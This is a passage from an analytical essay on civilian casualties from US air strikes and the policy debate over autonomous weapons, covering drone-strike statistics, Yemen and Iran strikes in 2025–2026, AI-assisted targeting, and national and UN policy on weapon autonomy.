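The estimate of two comes from comparing roughly 16 months on either side of the cut-off. With four years on either side, it falls to about one. The researchers call their main results statistically significant, but that depends on the version of the test. In the version that allows for the uncertainty in correcting the estimates for bias, none of these results passes the usual 5 per cent threshold (p is 0.10 for the short window and 0.23 for the long one). The researchers also found no jump at the cut-off when they looked at strikes individually instead of averaging them by month.

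#### The choice of July 2011

The cut-off is July 2011, although Obama didn't announce the rule until May 2013. Former officials told the researchers that the government had started applying the standard 18 to 30 months before the speech. If they are right, using the date of the speech would misclassify many strikes made under the new procedures as strikes made under the old ones.

But the researchers also used the casualty figures to confirm the date. They ran a structural break test, which finds the points where a series' trend changes most, and it identified July 2011. They then measured the change in casualties at that date.

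This makes a drop easier to find than it should be. If someone rolls a die once a month for eight years and then looks for the month after which the average fell most, they will always find one, even though the die never changed. An ordinary significance test at that month will overstate the evidence for a real drop. The researchers also tried every month from October 2010 to May 2013 and found the strongest result around the same date, but that check uses the same casualty data.

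The interviews are better evidence because the officials didn't derive their dates from the casualty figures. But they gave a range of a year, and they had been responsible for the policy, so they had some reason to credit it with the drop. Much of the drop could also be due to one strike in March 2011, which reportedly killed about 40 people at a tribal meeting in Datta Khel. It came just before the cut-off, in the months the method weights most heavily.

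The totals in the paper allow a simpler comparison. The middle row and the rates are worked out from them.

| Period | Strikes | Civilian deaths (midpoint of estimates) | Deaths per strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2011 | 263 | 607 | 2.3 |
| July 2011 to May 2013 | 106 | 83 | 0.8 |
| After May 2013 | 61 | 7 | 0.1 |

Even without one strike in October 2006 that killed 81 people, the rate in the first period would be 2.0. So the fall was large and continued after the speech, which looks more like officials gradually tightening their procedures than a sudden change in July 2011.

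Operators also gained experience over those years, and the CIA may have had fewer crowded compounds left on its list. Raman and colleagues estimate that the rule averted 320 civilian deaths, which credits it with the whole improvement. The rule probably caused some of the improvement, perhaps most of it, so two lives per strike is probably a high estimate.

Strikes also fell from about five a month before July 2011 to two a month after the speech. The study does not show how many militant attacks the abandoned strikes would have prevented. An army that programmed an autonomous weapon to fire only at people who were almost certainly fighters would face the same uncertainty, because the weapon would let many real fighters go.

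### Looser rules from 2017

In 2017 the United States relaxed its rules for air strikes in Afghanistan. James Mattis, then defence secretary, told Congress that autumn that he had dropped the requirement that Taliban fighters be close to American or Afghan forces before aircraft could attack them. The same year President Trump exempted parts of Somalia from the near-certainty rule, and recorded strikes and civilian deaths there both rose.

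Crawford (2020), in *Afghanistan's Rising Civilian Death Toll Due to Airstrikes, 2017-2020*, reports that US-led air strikes killed 330 per cent more civilians in the last full year of data under Trump than in Obama's last year. Part of that increase comes from the choice of starting point, but strikes between 2017 and 2019 still killed 95 per cent more civilians than those in the previous ten years.

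These are totals, so they do not show whether each strike became more dangerous to civilians or there were simply more strikes. Either way, the army accepted deaths that it had been trying to avoid eight years earlier. By then, officers had often heard the argument that killing civilians creates enemies, and several studies had supported it.

One explanation is that civilian deaths had come to endanger fewer American troops. The United States had about 100,000 troops in Afghanistan in 2010 and around a tenth as many in early 2017, so a bereaved family's revenge was much more likely to kill Afghan soldiers than Americans. The aims had changed too. Crawford describes all sides as escalating the violence to gain leverage in the talks between the United States and the Taliban. A government that wants a better deal within two years may accept some extra Taliban recruits if it expects to leave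 before those recruits make a difference.

The episode therefore doesn't prove that officials ignored the strategic damage, since they may have judged the extra strikes worth it, as the third position allows (3d). Still, it shows that a general argument about such damage isn't enough to keep an army restrained for long once its leaders want something else more.

### Yemen, and what became of the safeguards

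The Pentagon accepted in an August 2026 report to Congress that two American attacks in Yemen the year before had killed 80 and 68 civilians. According to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026), the only comparable admission was for a 2017 strike on Islamic State snipers that brought down a building and killed 105.

Both attacks were part of a seven-week campaign of more than 1,000 strikes on the Houthis, the Iranian-backed group that controls much of northern Yemen. Strikes on Ras Isa port on 17 April 2025 killed 80 people, mostly port workers, and injured 171. The other hit a detention centre. In a third incident, an attack on a sheikh's home in Sanaa, the Pentagon accepted five deaths.

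Airwars documented at least 224 civilian deaths in the campaign, nearly as many as in the previous 20 years of American strikes in Yemen. Misidentification probably did not cause the deaths at the port, because the planners knew they were attacking a port, and software that recognised a fuel depot perfectly would not have saved the people working there.

As in Pakistan, the United States had no patrols in Houthi territory and no tip line to lose. The campaign aimed to change the behaviour of a group that governed millions of people, rather than to persuade villagers to report their neighbours.

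The safeguards had also weakened. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan for reducing civilian harm, which provided for a specialist centre and for advisers in the combat commands. Airwars reports that the Trump administration has since abandoned many of its commitments to protecting civilians and cut funding for critical roles across the department. The centre and advisers were meant to spot rising rates of harm and warn headquarters, as CNA's analysts had done in Afghanistan. Without such warnings, commanders may not learn of a problem until a journalist asks about it.

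The US military still publishes the annual report on civilian harm that Congress has required since 2018, and few other countries' armed forces publish such counts. But the 2026 edition left out declared strikes in Nigeria and Syria that reportedly harmed civilians, and the attacks on boats that the government says were carrying drugs.

#### The school in Minab

A strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Emily Tripp, the director of Airwars, linked the strike to the port attack. She asked how such an advanced military could have made a "monumental mistake" and then repeated it in Iran less than a year later.

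AI's role in the strike is disputed. Newsweek wrote in November 2026 that press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. The Maven targeting system helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a person makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

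According to these accounts, Minab was at most a failure of AI-assisted targeting. If the intelligence was out of date, faster software could still have made things worse by leaving people less time to check it before the strike. An autonomous weapon sent to the same coordinates would have had the same problem unless it could recognise a school and abort the attack.

The Pentagon's report acknowledging the deaths at the port came out 16 months after that attack, and the school strike took place in between. Officers may have learned about Yemen in private before then, but the official account came too late to put pressure on anyone planning strikes on Iran.

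### Why a known cost may not restrain anyone

The delay between a mistaken strike and the extra attacks that follow matters less than one might expect. Suppose those attacks are spread evenly over six months and a unit makes mistakes at a steady rate. A unit that serves a year in the district will still be there for three-quarters of the resulting attacks, and one that serves six months will be there for half.

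A drone squadron based elsewhere faces none of these attacks, and even the infantry in the district may not face most of them. If Afghan police suffer three-quarters of the extra attacks, an infantry unit on a one-year tour will face less than a fifth of those its mistakes provoke.

#### When machines replace soldiers

Sparing troops is one of the best reasons to use machines, but the risk to troops also makes governments cautious. Raman and colleagues note that Obama authorised drone strikes outside declared war zones at ten times his predecessor's rate. Obama later said that the "machinery of it started becoming too easy". Drones still needed crews and analysts, who were scarce, and autonomous weapons would partly remove that limit too.

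The political scientist Erik Gartzke argues in *Blood and Robots* that replacing soldiers with machines also changes whom the enemy attacks. Insurgents who ambush a patrol may hope the deaths will turn the public in the soldiers' country against the war. Shooting down a drone does not have that effect. With no soldiers to kill, insurgents have a reason to attack other people, and civilians are often the easiest to reach.

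Whether retaliation for drone strikes restrains the army depends on which civilians it kills. Voters could punish a government whose drones led to bombings at home, so such bombings might restore the incentive for caution. After the American strikes in Pakistan, however, most victims of any retaliation were Pakistanis, who could not vote in American elections.

At least one attacker tried to reach Americans. In May 2010 Faisal Shahzad, who had trained with the Pakistani Taliban, left a car bomb in Times Square in New York. It failed to explode, and he later told a court that drone strikes were among his reasons. The CIA carried out more strikes in Pakistan that year than in any other. Officials evidently did not treat the attempt as a reason to stop, though a failed bombing is a poor test of how a government would respond to a successful one.

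Gartzke's argument is about incentives, and it leaves open that insurgents may attack the bases that launch the drones, or the local troops who work with them, before they turn to civilians. If an army uses autonomous weapons alongside patrols, insurgents also still have plenty of soldiers to attack.

#### Mistakes that never reach the records

Commanders can respond only to the harm they know about. In the Yemen campaign, the Pentagon accepted three of the 30 or more incidents that Airwars documented. Those three accounted for about two-thirds of the deaths, because incidents that kill many people, such as the 80 killed in a port, are difficult to overlook. The others killed two or three people each on average.

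Small incidents are most like a drone mistaking a farmer's hoe for a rifle. Suppose an army aims 10 per cent of its strikes at the wrong people and acknowledges one in ten of these mistakes. Its records will show a mistaken-strike share of about 1 per cent, well below the 8 per cent at which, on one set of assumptions, strikes stop reducing attacks. Commanders willing to act on that threshold could still wrongly conclude that their strikes were reducing attacks.

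Plans for new AI systems don't always include monitoring after deployment. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system once it was deployed. Some projects were at an early stage, so this may change. The division that helps teach staff the Pentagon's guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February.

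#### Enemies whose civilians don't phone

In a war between states, an attacker that harms civilians has little reason to worry about losing tips or driving people to join an insurgency (4c), especially if it doesn't plan to govern the places it strikes.

Mistakes in such a war can still matter. The Minab strike could make it harder for the United States to keep allies, use their bases or reach a settlement with Iran. But those effects depend on foreign governments and public opinion, and no study estimates them the way Condra and colleagues estimated extra attacks per incident. An officer arguing for restraint would have to weigh unmeasured diplomatic damage against the chance to hit a target that could be gone in an hour.

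### What states now decide about autonomy

A state that wants fewer mistakes can restrict autonomous weapons instead of refusing them. It can use them only on battlefields that civilians have left, use them only against targets such as warships or radars, or limit how long they search. Each of these restrictions should reduce mistakes, for the reasons given earlier, and none requires a person to approve each attack.

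#### The United States

American policy limits autonomous weapons but does not prohibit them. The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, which covers these weapons, in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*). The current version, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets guidelines meant to make failures less likely and less damaging, so the main reason it gives for the limits is reliability. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, summarised the directive in a letter to the Pentagon, writing that it is supposed to ensure that weapons work as intended, operate within a limited area and can be stopped.

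The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered a new version of the directive, is mostly about speed. It says earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy", and it calls for "technological overmatch". The update was due by 3 September, but no new version appears to have been made public by early December.

The White House memorandum mentions harm to civilians once, as something that precise AI-enabled operations can reduce. Arkin makes the same argument, which the memorandum uses as a reason to adopt AI faster. Its section on accountability covers free speech, surveillance and Americans' privacy, but not people under attack. However, the memorandum also requires AI systems to be reliable, and its definition of robustness includes performing well outside their intended conditions. If taken seriously, that would be a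 demanding test for a weapon trained in one country and used in another.

Senator Ruben Gallego came closest to making a strategic argument when he warned that a hurried revision could endanger American troops, allies and partners. His office also asked how the Pentagon would protect civilians in countries that host American forces. Those governments could object after an accident, much as Karzai did. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel has backed its own rules, though its approval does not make them law.

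In a January 2026 speech quoted by NPR, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". On 30 September he announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to fix a purchasing system that can't keep up with technological change, according to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026). On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for establishing the command.

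Some of the firmest resistance came from Anthropic, a supplier. Arms Control Today reports that the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. In February and March, the Pentagon took what the magazine calls unprecedented coercive action against the company. The White House memorandum of June then ordered the government to ensure that no company could block or disable an AI system that U.S. forces depend on, so a limit that exists only in a supplier's contract is unlikely to last.

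#### Russia, Ukraine and Britain

Russia has apparently sent drones to Zaporizhzhia that choose a final target without an operator. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), Russia publicly maintains that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons, and that talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. This is an argument against new rules, but Russia probably wants the weapons because jamming can cut drones off from their operators.

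Jamming is also Ukraine's main stated reason for adding autonomy to its drones. In many of them, an operator picks the target, and software keeps the drone on course if the signal fails in the last few hundred metres. Such a drone would count as semi-autonomous under the American directive. Ukraine also has fewer soldiers than Russia, so it would like one operator to control several drones. Ukrainian forces mostly use these drones along a front line that many civilians have left, which limits the danger to civilians even where the software does not.

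In a 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, Britain's Ministry of Defence opposed weapons that identify and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", giving legal and ethical reasons. Such involvement can mean setting a weapon's limits before launch, so the policy does not require anyone to approve each attack.

The Strategic Defence Review of 2025 puts more emphasis on speed and firepower. It proposed that crewed equipment should make up only a fifth of the army's mix, with reusable drones and expendable weapons, including one-way attack drones, making up the rest. It also promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027 that would connect sensors to weapons so that forces can strike sooner. Neither plan specifies how many of the weapons would choose their own targets.

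#### The Geneva conference

In November 2026 the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, met in Geneva to review it. They could not agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST reports that they instead gave a group of government experts until the end of 2028, starting in 2027, to draft an international instrument. The states will decide after that whether it should be legally binding.

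Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting treaty negotiations immediately. Campaigners counted 98 states as supporting a binding agreement or open to negotiating one. But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia also raised procedural objections.

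Supporters of a treaty mostly based their arguments on law and accountability. JURIST reports that most of the governments believe the laws of war were not written for automated decisions about targets. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) says the seven-country proposal aimed to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. Nobody in either account argues that mistaken strikes would help the enemy recruit.

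This may be because a government that believes a weapon's mistakes would make it lose a war can stop using the weapon without waiting for a treaty, and might even be glad to see an enemy keep it. The strategic harm from those mistakes gives a state reason to restrain itself, but little reason to bind others unless it fears they will fight on its territory.

The experts can still choose between a ban and limits. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed the same ban since 2021, and would also ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on the types of target, the area and duration of use, and use where civilians are present. A state that accepted all these rules could still use autonomous weapons against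 ships or missiles, but not to find and attack insurgents in a village.
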